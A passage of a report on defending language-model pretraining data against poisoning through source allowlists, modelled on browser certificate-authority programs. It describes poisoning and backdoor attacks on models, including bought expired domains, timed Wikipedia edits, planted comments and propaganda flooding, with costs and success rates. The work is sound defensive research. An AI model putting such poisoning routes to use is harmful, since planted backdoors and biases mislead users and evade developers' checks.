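| Comma, shorter run | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
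| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| Comma, longer run | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

Models trained on the chosen sources did slightly better on average than Meta's Llama models given the same amount of training. They did much better on programming and much worse on everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues link the weak scores on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, to a shortage of personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sports.

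Llama 1 and 2 date from 2023, however, and developers have since become better at filtering web text. In a more controlled experiment, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on FineWeb, a web corpus, averaged 43.7 across seven tests, and the one trained on Comma, which is openly licensed, averaged 40.8. The Comma model was level on academic knowledge but 8 points behind on HellaSwag. A good web corpus therefore still beats the best openly licensed one, mainly on everyday knowledge.

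Qwen3's scores suggest that the larger drawback of an allowlist is having less text to train on. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, about 78 times as much distinct text as the Common Pile holds, if none of the 36 trillion was repeated. Part of Qwen3's lead must come from better methods and more computing power, but those methods still need a lot of text. Common Corpus, the largest fully open collection, has about 2 trillion tokens, while Langlais and colleagues report that recent well-documented models were trained on 14 to 36 trillion.

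*Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes TinyComma, a smaller successor to Comma with 1.8 billion parameters, trained on 169.5 billion tokens from the Common Pile. It did better than openly licensed models of similar size, but worse than the Comma models and models trained on text with copyright risks. None of this directly measures what a frontier model would lose.

Developers can remove a small share of training data with almost no loss in a model's abilities. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed between 8% and 9% of documents from a training set to keep a model ignorant of dangerous biology, and saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They filtered by topic and made up the lost volume by reusing other text. A developer could probably drop the least trustworthy tenth of the web with as little loss, but an allowlist would usually remove much more than that.

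These experiments are an imperfect guide to how much data a security list would exclude, because their designers chose sources for their licences. A developer worried about poison could pay for newspapers and textbooks that the Common Pile leaves out because they have no open licence. The same developer might reject Stack Exchange and Wikimedia's sites, which together supplied 22% of Comma's main training mixture, because strangers write the text.

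### Who gets left out

Allowlists could hurt speakers of smaller languages most. The Common Pile is mainly English, and Kandpal and colleagues removed most text in other languages before training. Common Corpus is deliberately multilingual, but only nine of its languages have at least 10 billion tokens. Even for Turkish, which has tens of millions of speakers, much of the training data comes from the open web. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a small Turkish model whose sources include three collections derived from Common Crawl, plus pages from two Common Crawl releases in 2026. Without these web sources, its pretraining data would consist mostly of Wikipedia, synthetic text and English mathematics.

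Languages with little text online need protection the most. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* points out that an attacker can saturate them more easily. A strict list would protect Turkish or Estonian from flooding, but it would also remove much of the honest writing a model needs to learn the language well. A sensible developer would recruit reviewers who know the local publishers, since an English-speaking team is likely to approve only a few famous ones.

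Specialists who publish on their own sites face a similar problem. The best page on repairing an old tractor may be on a retired mechanic's blog that no reviewer has heard of. Reviewers also can't use track records to tell a new local newspaper from a propaganda site launched the same week. If approval depends on reputation, the list will favour established publishers, and their errors and biases will carry more weight in the model.

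Informal speech is easier to recover, though it takes work. Kandpal and colleagues included chat logs from the Ubuntu software community going back to 2004, and also picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed over a million videos. After filtering, the transcripts came to 4.7 billion tokens, or 0.47% of the training mixture.

When browser makers exclude a certificate authority, they do much less harm to everyone else than AI developers do when they leave a site off a data allowlist. The affected websites can get new certificates from another authority, and visitors see the same pages as before. A writer whose site is missing from the allowlist has no equivalent substitute, except perhaps publishing on a large platform that the developer has approved. If many writers did that, more of the web would move to sites where one approval covers millions of strangers.

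### Hard lists and tiers

A developer can avoid some of these losses with a tiered system, which uses less text from unlisted sources instead of excluding them. The Common Pile already has tiers, though they are based on quality. Kandpal and colleagues used a quarter of the patent text, all of the court decisions once, and the research papers in their largest academic collection six times. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* proposes a version for security that would give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in.

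If an attack needs a fixed number of documents in the training data, a tier only increases how many the attacker must plant. When the developer uses a random fraction *w* of a tier, an attacker who wants *d* poisoned documents in the training data must plant about *d*/*w*. The table applies this formula to the 250-document backdoor and to Pravda's 40,000 pages.

| Fraction of the tier used | Documents to plant for 250 to get through | Pravda pages left out of 40,000 |
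|---|---|---|
| All | 250 | 40,000 |
| A quarter | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 25,000 | 400 |
| None (hard list) | No number is enough | 0 |

Using a quarter of the tier would defeat an attacker who planted 250 documents, because only about 60 would remain, but the attacker could plant 1,000 with little extra work by using software to write the pages. If the developer uses only 1% of the tier, it gives up nearly as much text as with a hard list, and a campaign the size of Pravda still gets hundreds of pages through. A tier is much better at limiting general damage, which depends on the poison's share of the data. If poison is spread evenly through the open web, cutting the web's share of training from 90% to 30% cuts the poison's share by two-thirds.

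Repeating trusted sources increases a model's exposure to any poison they contain. If a developer uses a source six times, a poisoned document in it appears six times in training. It is unclear whether six copies do as much harm as six different poisoned documents, but a developer should at least vet the most heavily repeated sources most carefully.

Quality is a poor guide to which sources to trust. Developers usually save their best text for the final stage of training, and in TinyComma's case 70% of that stage came from Wikimedia, the family of sites that includes Wikipedia. Wikipedia's articles are well written, but almost anyone can edit them. A developer who wants tiers for security has to rank sources by how hard it is for an outsider to insert text.

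A hard list is most practical in that final stage, because the stage is short. Comma's final stage used 37.7 billion tokens, less than 4% of the one-trillion-token run. A developer could fill that stage entirely from closely vetted sources and still use the wider web earlier. This would help if the effects of early poison fade, as Wei and colleagues found for memorised text. Nobody has yet shown that backdoors fade in the same way, so early data would still need some protection.

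### Can other data replace the open web?

Developers now buy, commission and generate a lot of text, and some of it could replace what a list removes. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford these alternatives and already use them, but they still crawl the web. They evidently think the open web adds something, although their public summaries don't show how much.

Synthetic text is the only alternative that is clearly available in large enough quantities. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of it for Arcee's Trinity models, the largest of which trained on 17 trillion tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). But DatologyAI made about 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens by rephrasing web text, so most of the synthetic text still came from the open web.

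Rephrasing removes some poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found that rephrasing destroyed the unnatural strings used in gibberish attacks, but kept about two-thirds of planted claims that favoured one product or company over another. A good paraphrase should keep such claims, since its purpose is to preserve meaning. Rephrasing may therefore help against crude backdoors, but it would do little against Pravda.

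A developer could instead rephrase only text from listed sources. Ten versions of everything in the Common Pile would come to about 4.6 trillion tokens, which would narrow the gap in volume considerably. The new versions would still lack whatever the original sources lacked, including most hobby blogs and nearly all Turkish text. Commissioned writing could fill some of those gaps, but someone would first have to notice them and find people who know the subject or speak the language.

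## How a source gets onto the list: admission and audit

Someone has to decide which sources a developer should trust. Browser makers face the same decision about certificate authorities (CAs) and have published detailed rules for it. Many of those rules would also work for a website or a data vendor, but they mostly test how well an organisation is run, and a well-run organisation can still publish poisoned data. Browser makers can also count on CAs to cooperate, because a CA that browsers don't trust has almost nothing to sell, whereas most publishers don't need an AI developer's approval for anything.

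### How a certificate authority gets in

Google and Mozilla follow similar procedures. Google describes its own in Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) and Google Chrome's *Apply for Inclusion* (2025), while version 3.1 of Mozilla's root store policy took effect in July 2026. A new CA goes through roughly these steps:

1. The CA creates a root key while an auditor watches. Neither company accepts a key that is more than five years old when the CA applies.
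2. It publishes a document explaining how it checks applicants, protects its keys and cancels certificates. Its practices must meet the Baseline Requirements, a set of common rules for the whole industry.
3. An independent auditor examines the CA. Google wants at least one complete audit before the CA applies, preferably covering 180 days or more.
4. The CA enters its certificates, audit reports and contact details in the Common CA Database (CCADB), which several root programs share, and submits its request there.
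5. Root program staff check that the application is complete and then open it to public discussion, where anyone can raise an objection. In January 2026 Mozilla gave the length of this discussion as six weeks.
6. The staff review all the evidence, including the discussion, and decide.

A CA that meets every requirement can still be refused. Google admits a CA only if its value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of trusting it, and it turns away CAs that don't offer a broad service to the public. Both companies reserve the right to refuse without giving reasons. Mozilla charges no fee and lets anyone appeal a decision, but a committee of Firefox's own technical leaders hears the appeal.

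Google makes no promise about how long admission will take. Mozilla's list had 30 requests in March 2026, according to Wilson's *Mozilla News* (2026). In 25 of them, the certificate authority was still supplying information or Mozilla was still verifying it, and only one was in public discussion. AI developers work much faster. OpenAI gathered some of its data for GPT-6 Astra four weeks before release, so a six-week discussion of a new source starting then would have ended after the model was released.

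### Yearly audits and other duties

After admission, a CA must undergo a full audit at least once a year, with no gaps between the periods covered, until it destroys the root key or the root program removes it. There are two main audit schemes. CPA Canada, an accountancy body, runs WebTrust and licenses the auditors. The other scheme uses standards from ETSI, a European standards institute, and Google accepts it only at its discretion. Under WebTrust, a CA that serves websites needs separate audits of its general operations, its compliance with the Baseline Requirements and its network security.

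The CA chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Root programs try to limit this conflict of interest. Under the CCADB (2026) policy, a CA must publish each audit report, normally within 92 days of the end of the audit period. The report must list the audit team's qualifications, the sites the team did and did not visit, and every known incident. Auditors may not describe a breach of the rules as a mere "recommendation". If a report is inadequate, a root program can demand another at the CA's expense, and can insist on a different auditor. Root programs don't normally remove a CA just because an auditor found faults, so CAs have less reason to seek a lenient auditor.

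Even with these measures, auditors have sometimes missed serious failures. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* acknowledges that ordinary audit reports contain little detail about what the auditor tested. Wilson (2026), in *MRSP 3.1*, likewise wanted to close the gap between auditors' general opinions and the underlying controls. For audit periods starting in July 2027 or later, Mozilla will require a more detailed report that describes each control, how the auditor tested it and the result. The CA can keep this report private but must give it to Mozilla within 30 days of a request.

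CAs have other duties between audits. They must use a public bug tracker to report every failure to follow the rules, even if they think it did no harm. They must tell Google about a sale at least 30 days beforehand, where the law allows. Neither Google nor Mozilla lets a CA assume that its new owner will inherit browsers' trust, and Mozilla holds another public discussion if a sale creates new risks.

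Google and Mozilla also stop trusting a root for websites once its key is 15 years old, so the CA has to apply again with a new one. Google originally proposed seven years but extended the limit after hearing from CAs and studying how widely browsers recognised their certificates (Google Chrome, *Moving Forward, Together*, 2026). From September 2027, Google will also generally allow each owner only two roots, to reduce the number of keys an attacker could target.

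### Who makes the rules and who enforces them

Browser makers have this power because nobody will buy certificates from a CA that no root store accepts, either directly or through another CA, as Grindal and colleagues explain. No law gave browser makers this power. One person the researchers interviewed recalled that CAs issued certificates without any rules for the first ten years, from 1995 to 2005.

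The common rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, an unincorporated industry group that grew out of a 2005 meeting. In 2023 its voting members were 55 CAs and 11 browser makers. A proposal needs the support of a majority of the browser makers and two-thirds of the CAs that vote, so each side can block the other. They usually agree. Grindal and colleagues counted 192 ballots since 2013, and the browser makers voted in favour and the CAs against in only four of them.

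One of these disputes showed that browser makers have the final say. In 2019 Google proposed cutting the maximum life of a certificate to about 13 months. All seven browser makers that took part voted for it, but only 35% of the CAs did, so it failed. Apple then imposed the limit on its own, and Mozilla and Google followed. CAs had to comply if they wanted Apple's devices to accept their new certificates. The Forum has since agreed to cut the maximum from 398 days to 47 by March 2029.

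Ordinary users and website owners have no vote. Grindal and colleagues argue that browser makers represent users fairly well, because they want people to feel safe online and don't profit from excluding certificate authorities unfairly. The point about profit is weaker for Google, which runs its own certificate authority, Google Trust Services.

### When a law tells browsers whom to recognise

Some European certificate providers think browser makers have too much power. European Signature Dialog (2023), which speaks for such providers, complained that there was "no recourse or oversight" when a browser maker rejected a certificate authority. It supported a change to eIDAS, the European Union's regulation on electronic identification.

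The change, which became law in 2024, concerns qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs), which confirm the legal identity of whoever runs a website. EU member states keep official lists of the companies that issue them. Better Regulation's *Article 45 Requirements for qualified certificates for website authentication* (2024) requires browser makers to recognise QWACs and display the identity details in them. Better Regulation's *Article 45a Cybersecurity precautionary measures* (2024) allows browser makers to take precautions only when they have substantiated concerns about a security breach or loss of integrity involving particular certificates.

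Browser makers and internet groups opposed the proposal in 2023. Mozilla warned that the failure of any one CA could compromise communications with any website, in a statement that European Signature Dialog reproduced and disputed. Mozilla also thought the law could make state surveillance easier, according to Biometric Update's *Mozilla steps up its attack on revising EU’s eIDAS regulations*. Internet Society's *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet* (2023) called the draft ambiguous and noted that browsers' own requirements were stricter in some respects. A root program can drop a CA for repeated carelessness before anyone proves a breach. Browsers would lose that option if they had to trust every provider on a government's list to secure connections.

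The final law partly meets these objections. In its preamble, the European Union describes recognition as accepting the identity information in a QWAC, and leaves browser makers free to secure connections as they think best. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025), which sets technical standards that apply from 6 January 2027, repeats this point. It also allows a QWAC to be tied to another certificate. A browser could then secure the connection with an ordinary certificate from a CA in its own root store, and use the QWAC only to display the owner's name. Industry groups were still debating the details in September 2025, when Bitkom argued in *eIDAS Implementing Act* (2025) that QWAC providers should not have to be in browsers' root stores.

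European Signature Dialog had a point about accountability, since an appeal to Mozilla's own committee is a weak check on Mozilla, and Google doesn't have to give reasons. But a government that controls the list can force browsers to accept a risk that falls on everyone who uses them. Separating identity from trust is a sensible compromise that would also suit training data. A public register could confirm who owns a news site, and the developer would decide whether to train on it. A law that made developers accept every publisher a government approved would be far more dangerous, because some governments run propaganda outlets.

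### What governments advise about training data

The fullest official advice on vetting data is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It advises organisations to use only "authoritative sources" where possible and to record where their data came from. It also advises them to strongly consider requiring suppliers to certify that datasets and models are free of known compromised data.

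However, the agencies call deciding which domains to trust in a web crawl "ad-hoc and insufficient", and recommend relying on agreement between many sites. They say organisations that lack the resources to check crawled data properly should avoid it until some kind of "trust infrastructure" exists.

These positions are compatible because a developer can check different things in a curated dataset and in a web crawl. A dataset has a curator who can freeze its contents, sign a copy and answer for mistakes, while a crawl has no curator and no agreed original to compare a changed page against. Choosing domains by reputation supplies neither, so a developer who approves a famous newspaper is guessing how it protects its pages. The agencies seem to object to lists with no evidence behind them. Browsers' root stores had much the same weakness before the industry agreed on common rules and audits.

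The recommended certification is also fairly weak, because a supplier that hasn't noticed 250 poisoned documents in a dataset can honestly certify that it knows of no poison there. The certificate would still be useful if it required the supplier to describe its checks and report any problems it found later.

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that use AI, and their advice is less useful to companies that train frontier models. They consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods for filtering such large amounts of data. Their suggestion to add clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples now looks doubtful, because Souly and colleagues found later that year that this gave no visible protection against simple backdoors.

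### Admission tests for a website

Most of the tests for a CA have an equivalent for a website. The table shows what each would involve and how much an auditor could establish.

| Test | What a CA must do | What a website could do | What an auditor could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the domain | Check that each applicant controls its domain | Make a requested change to its domain | Whether the applicant controls the domain now |
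| Editorial process | Publish its procedures and follow them | Publish its rules for approving text | Whether staff follow the rules, but not whether they judge well |
| Account security | Protect accounts that can issue certificates | Protect accounts that can publish or edit | Whether the protections exist and work |
| Third-party content | Answer for other organisations that issue certificates under its root | Review outsiders' text or label it clearly | Whether the reviews happen and the labels are complete |
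| Change history | Keep old versions of its procedures available | Keep dated versions of every page | Whether the record is complete, but not why someone made an edit |
| Incident contact | Name at least two contacts and a shared email address | Do the same, and report break-ins | Whether the contacts respond and the site reports known incidents |

Domain control is the easiest to test, and software could repeat the check before every crawl. Repeating it matters because a domain can change hands without any visible change to the site. The new owner should have to apply again, as the new owner of a certificate authority might.

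Account security is almost as straightforward. Mozilla requires CAs to use multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password, on accounts that can directly cause a certificate to be issued. A newspaper could require the same of everyone who can publish or edit an article. An auditor can try to log in without the second proof and check whether former employees still have access.

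Editorial rules are harder to test unless the publisher writes them precisely. From July 2027, Mozilla will require certificate authorities (CAs) to describe their practices in explicit, bounded and verifiable terms, and will forbid words such as "promptly" where a CA could reasonably give a number. That standard would rule out "Our editors review articles carefully" but allow "An editor other than the author approves every article before publication, and our software records the editor's name." An auditor could test the second rule by picking 100 articles and looking for the recorded names.

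Mozilla's rules for certificate authorities are hardest to adapt to third-party content. Mozilla holds the owner of a root certificate responsible for every certificate issued under it, even by another company. Few publishers would accept the same responsibility for readers' comments. They could instead mark comments, guest posts and advertisements in the page's code so that crawlers can skip them. An auditor could check that every part of the site where outsiders can add content is labelled correctly.

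Wikipedia shows why a developer shouldn't reduce these tests to a single score. Its public edit history is far better than most newspapers', but most changes appear before anyone reviews them. A developer could reject the live site and still accept a snapshot that someone has checked.

### Where an audit runs out

Passing all six tests doesn't make a source safe. A state propaganda outlet such as RT could control its domain, secure its accounts, publish no comments, have a strict editorial process and still publish propaganda, because its editors choose it. Developers who relied on the tests alone might admit RT and reject a retired mechanic's blog about tractors because no second editor approves the posts.

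An auditor could read some of the articles, but sampling is a poor way to find a small amount of poison. Suppose a site has a million pages, of which 250 are poisoned. A random sample of 1,000 pages has only a 22% chance of including even one of them:

1 − (1 − 0.00025)<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.22

An auditor would have to read about 12,000 pages to raise that chance to 95%, and would still have to recognise the poison. Checking who can publish on the source is a better use of the auditor's time than reading its pages.

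Someone must therefore judge whether a source is likely to deceive, and whether its text is worth the risk. Root programs make a similar judgement when they weigh a CA's value against its risks, and they don't leave it to auditors. Public discussion could help developers, since a Turkish journalist may know that a respectable-looking local site belongs to a political party, but it would also attract people who simply dislike a publisher's politics. Developers should at least record their reasons and distinguish "we could not verify who controls this site" from "we think this site misleads its readers", because a publisher can fix the first problem by supplying evidence.

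The number of sources also makes auditing difficult. If one auditor needed a week for each source, auditing 1,000 sources every year would take about 20 auditors, and 10,000 would take more than 200. A developer would probably have to reserve full audits for the sources that contribute most to training, especially in its final stage, and use automated checks for the rest.

Approvals should also expire much sooner than a CA's 15 years. A website can change its owner, staff and publishing software in a year. Developers should record owners as well as domains, because a network of 150 sites under common control is effectively one source.

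### Who could run the list

The simplest arrangement is for each developer to keep its own list, as browser makers do. The developer is responsible for the model and can act as soon as it finds a problem. But it wants a lot of cheap text, so it will be tempted to admit a large source with weak controls. When it decides whether to trust a publisher, it may also be negotiating a licence with that publisher or fighting it in court over copyright. If the list is secret, attackers will find it harder to choose targets, but outsiders can't point out mistakes.

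Separate lists would also burden publishers, who might face a different audit from every developer. CAs avoid some of this burden by putting their evidence in the CCADB, where each root program can use it to reach its own decision. AI developers could build a similar database of owners, audit reports and incidents. They would not have to reveal how much of each source they used.

An industry body could write common admission rules, much as the CA/Browser Forum does. Publishers would probably push for requirements that are cheaper to meet and developers for stricter ones, so developers would need to be free to set stricter rules on their own, as Apple did in 2019. Small publishers and ordinary users would also need seats, since no other member would reliably represent them. The body should not run a single compulsory list, because one bad decision could then put the same poison into every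 company's model.

A government that ran the allowlist could compel publishers to take part, but it would also gain influence over what models learn about it. Grindal and colleagues give several reasons why states have not run the certificate system: the web crosses borders, the companies that operate it understand how it works better than states do, and governments are themselves potential attackers. The same reasons apply to training data. Governments could still set disclosure rules without choosing the sources. For instance, the European Commission could add a question about defences against poisoning to its template for training summaries.

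A data trust is an independent body that manages data on behalf of the people who supply it. It could represent thousands of small sites, spread the cost of checks between them and negotiate with developers. Automation could lower the cost of joining. The non-profit CA Let's Encrypt uses it to issue basic certificates for free, and Grindal and colleagues traced 61% of the certificates in a sample of about 487,000 web addresses to Let's Encrypt. A trust could automate tests of domain control in the same way, though it would still need people to assess editors and motives. A fixed budget would be safer than a fee for every source admitted, which would give the trust the same incentive to be lenient as an auditor paid by a CA.

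The best of these arrangements is probably for developers to share a database and minimum rules, but for each to make its own final decision on which sources to admit. The company whose model could be poisoned remains responsible for that decision, and one company's mistake doesn't have to affect the others.

### Why would a publisher agree to an audit?

None of this works unless publishers take part, and they have much less reason to than certificate authorities do. A newspaper that refuses an audit keeps its readers, subscribers and advertisers. Many websites don't want AI companies to use their work at all, so threatening to leave them off the list would not persuade them to accept an audit.

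A developer could instead make an audit a condition of a paid licence, as long as the licence fee comfortably exceeded the audit's cost. If an audit cost $20,000 (an invented figure), a publisher with a million-dollar licence would probably accept it, but a blogger who expected $200 would not. Developers would have to pay for small sites' audits themselves or do without them. Paying sources to join the list would also attract people who build websites just to collect the money.

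Developers have the most leverage over data vendors and labelling companies, which depend on selling to them. The comparison with CAs works well here because losing a few large customers could ruin a vendor. A developer can write the right to inspect into the contract from the start, and can choose and pay the auditor itself. This would avoid the main conflict of interest in CA audits and give the developer the full findings, which Mozilla has had to write a new rule to get.

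Developers could do many checks on a source without the publisher's help. They can look up changes in a domain's registration, see whether strangers can post, and compare copies of a page saved at different times. But they can't see who has an editor's password or whether anyone reviewed an article. A source checked only from outside therefore deserves less trust than one that has opened its systems to an auditor, even if its articles are better.

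For publishers, the closest equivalent to a CA's market access would be visibility in AI search. If a developer used the same list to choose which websites its chatbot cited, admission could bring a publisher readers, and many more publishers would accept an audit. But this would also give AI companies great power over which publications people see. A publisher that didn't want its work used for training might have to choose between allowing it and losing its audience. Developers should therefore let publishers apply for search without also agreeing to training.

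## How poison enters through sources already on the list

When developers approve a source, they know only what it was like on the day they checked it. Afterwards, the site's domain can change hands, strangers can post on its pages, or someone can steal an editor's password, all without the developers noticing. An attacker can use any of these openings to put poisoned data into a source that is already approved. Researchers have measured some of these openings, mostly by simulation, because planting real poison could harm people.

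### Domains that change hands

A developer who puts a domain on an allowlist assumes that its owner won't change. But domain registrations expire, and if the owner forgets to renew, anyone can buy the name. A crawler using the list will then collect the buyer's content as if the trusted publisher had written it.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured this problem in datasets of captioned images. Maintainers usually publish such a dataset as a list of web addresses and captions, because storing the images would cost too much or raise legal problems. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years later, and may receive something different from what the maintainer saw. The researchers use the term "split-view poisoning" for attacks that exploit this gap.

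"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" found that for less than $60 a year, an attacker could buy enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets, LAION-400M or COYO-700M. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. The table shows the exposure of several datasets, and the figures in the last column are minimums.

| Dataset | Released | Share of data on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
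|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| Conceptual Captions (CC3M) | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 0.24% | 0.02% |

Older datasets are generally more exposed, but new ones are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000 in total.

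People were still downloading these datasets. The team bought several expired domains from each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The captions stayed the same, as they would in a real attack. The model misclassified the targeted image as intended in 60% of cases. The researchers looked for signs that anyone had poisoned CC3M or LAION-400M this way and found none.

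Text corpora are less exposed in one respect, because Common Crawl stores the words of each page. Buying a domain after a crawl doesn't alter the stored copy, but the next crawl will collect whatever the new owner has published. The site's certificate won't reveal the change of ownership, because the new owner can get a valid one, as Carlini and colleagues did from Let's Encrypt for the expired domains they bought.

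The researchers proposed using cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes at all. The dataset's maintainer publishes a hash for each image, and the user's software discards any image that doesn't match. After hearing from the researchers, the maintainers of six datasets added hashes. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to the downloading tool behind about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes when the researchers updated the paper.

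Published hashes protect a dataset only if the people downloading it check them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them.

The larger problem is that legitimate files change. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals from 2018. Rejecting every image whose hash had changed would therefore discard 62% of those still online, though resizing an image or saving it in another format is enough to change its hash. A fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can design an image to match it.

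Web pages change often, as editors correct articles and update prices. A hash can't verify a new article, because there is no approved copy to compare it with. For a live site, the developer has to check ownership repeatedly and suspend the site from the allowlist if its registration has lapsed or been transferred. Hashes are much more useful for text that the developer has already collected and approved, since a stored snapshot should never change.

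### Edits timed for a snapshot

Anyone who uses a snapshot assumes that the source was sound when it was copied. Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken during those minutes keeps the bad edit permanently. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for an attack that exploits this.

To estimate how often this attack would work, the researchers studied how English Wikipedia made its snapshots and how quickly its editors undid bad edits. At the time, the site produced a snapshot twice a month. Each took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order, so the researchers could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. In 18 months of edits, about 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. From these findings, they estimated that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end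 up in the snapshot.

This threat is often more modest than "6.5% of Wikipedia" suggests, because poisoning that much of the site would mean editing every article on it. The researchers expected bans and limits on editing to stop anyone long before then. At a 6.5% success rate, getting 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot would take about 3,800 malicious edits, which would be hard to make in a day without attracting attention. But the estimate is based on only one attempt per article, and a persistent attacker could try again after an edit is reverted. The researchers made no edits themselves, so nobody has tested the figure directly.

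Smaller editions of Wikipedia are often easier targets. The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found 22 of them more exposed than English. The median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Snapshots of small editions take less time and are easier to predict. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia, so the easiest languages to attack may also have the least other text to dilute the poison.

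Carlini and colleagues suggested two repairs. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, so an attacker would have to keep an edit in place all day to be sure it entered the snapshot. Editors took about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so the team calculated that random ordering would protect 89.5% of articles. Wikipedia could also make a snapshot, wait a day, and apply any corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Editors had undone about half of bad edits after five minutes and 90% after a day, so the wait would cut the surviving vandalism to about a fifth. Neither repair helps with an edit that looks legitimate, such as the citations of Pravda sites that DFRLab found on Wikipedia.

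The researchers told the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, about the weakness, and its staff acknowledged it. The foundation has since rebuilt much of its snapshot system, as its public engineering records show:

- Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) reports that it stopped making mid-month snapshots in January 2026. An attacker now has one opportunity a month instead of two, but a monthly snapshot can be just as predictable.
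- According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025), the new system can draw on a table of current articles that updates every day. The 6.5% estimate describes the old system and may not apply to this one. The old system still produces one important file of current articles, though.
- The new files come with hashes, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) describes. These show whether a file has changed since its release, but if the snapshot contains a bad edit, the poisoned file will match its hash perfectly.

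None of these records mentions random ordering or a delay for corrections, although the foundation may have introduced them elsewhere.

A developer can take precautions without waiting for Wikimedia to act. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* describes a service that scores each revision by how likely editors are to undo it. A developer could keep the previous version of an article whenever the score is high. The service also flags articles less than 90 days old that no experienced editor has reviewed. Wikimedia Enterprise lets customers choose when to refresh their copy, so a developer could use a private schedule that outsiders can't easily predict.

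A simpler method is to use the edit history to select each article's newest version that has stood for at least a week. Pretraining data is months old by the time a model is released, so an extra week makes almost no difference.

### Comments from strangers

Developers usually list a news site or blog for what its staff write, but the crawler may also collect the comments readers post under the articles. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how often a planted comment would reach a training corpus.

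The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 release of Common Crawl for comment sections. In saved copies of pages with comments, they then replaced some of the comments with their own, which averaged 37.5 words. They posted nothing on real websites. They then ran the pages through the text extractor and filters used for Dolma 3.

| Stage | Share that passes | Share left so far |
|---|---|---|
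| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The extractor keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% | 0.13% |

(The paper's introduction gives the final figure as 0.15%.) The filters caused most of the reduction, but they weren't detecting poison. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%, and much of the loss came from general rules about page quality and a requirement that the text be in English.

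At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus:

250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

This figure is rough and could be too high or too low. It assumes that the attacker picks pages at random, and 97% of pages have no comments. On an allowlisted site known to have a comment section, the first stage no longer applies and about 4% of planted comments would survive, so an attacker would need to plant only about 6,300 comments for 250 to survive. But many comment sections aren't open to everyone. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, the researchers found that visitors could post without an account on only 84,429, or 23%. If only those pages count, the random attack would need about 820,000 attempts.

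Comments are also much shorter than the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, which averaged 1,680 tokens each. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens. If an attack needs the same total amount of poisoned text, it would take about 8,400 surviving comments and more than six million attempts on random pages. Nobody has tested whether the number of comments or the total amount of text is what matters, so 190,000 attempts is best read as a low estimate for an attacker who isn't targeting particular sites.

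The researchers also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. But an attacker would have to try to post a comment on every page in Common Crawl to reach that share, and each comment would be only a small part of its page.

To test whether such comments would change a model, the team trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included poison favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model gave the statement favouring the attacker's choice a higher probability. The table shows the increase over a clean model, in percentage points.

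| Model size | Poison's share of tokens | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
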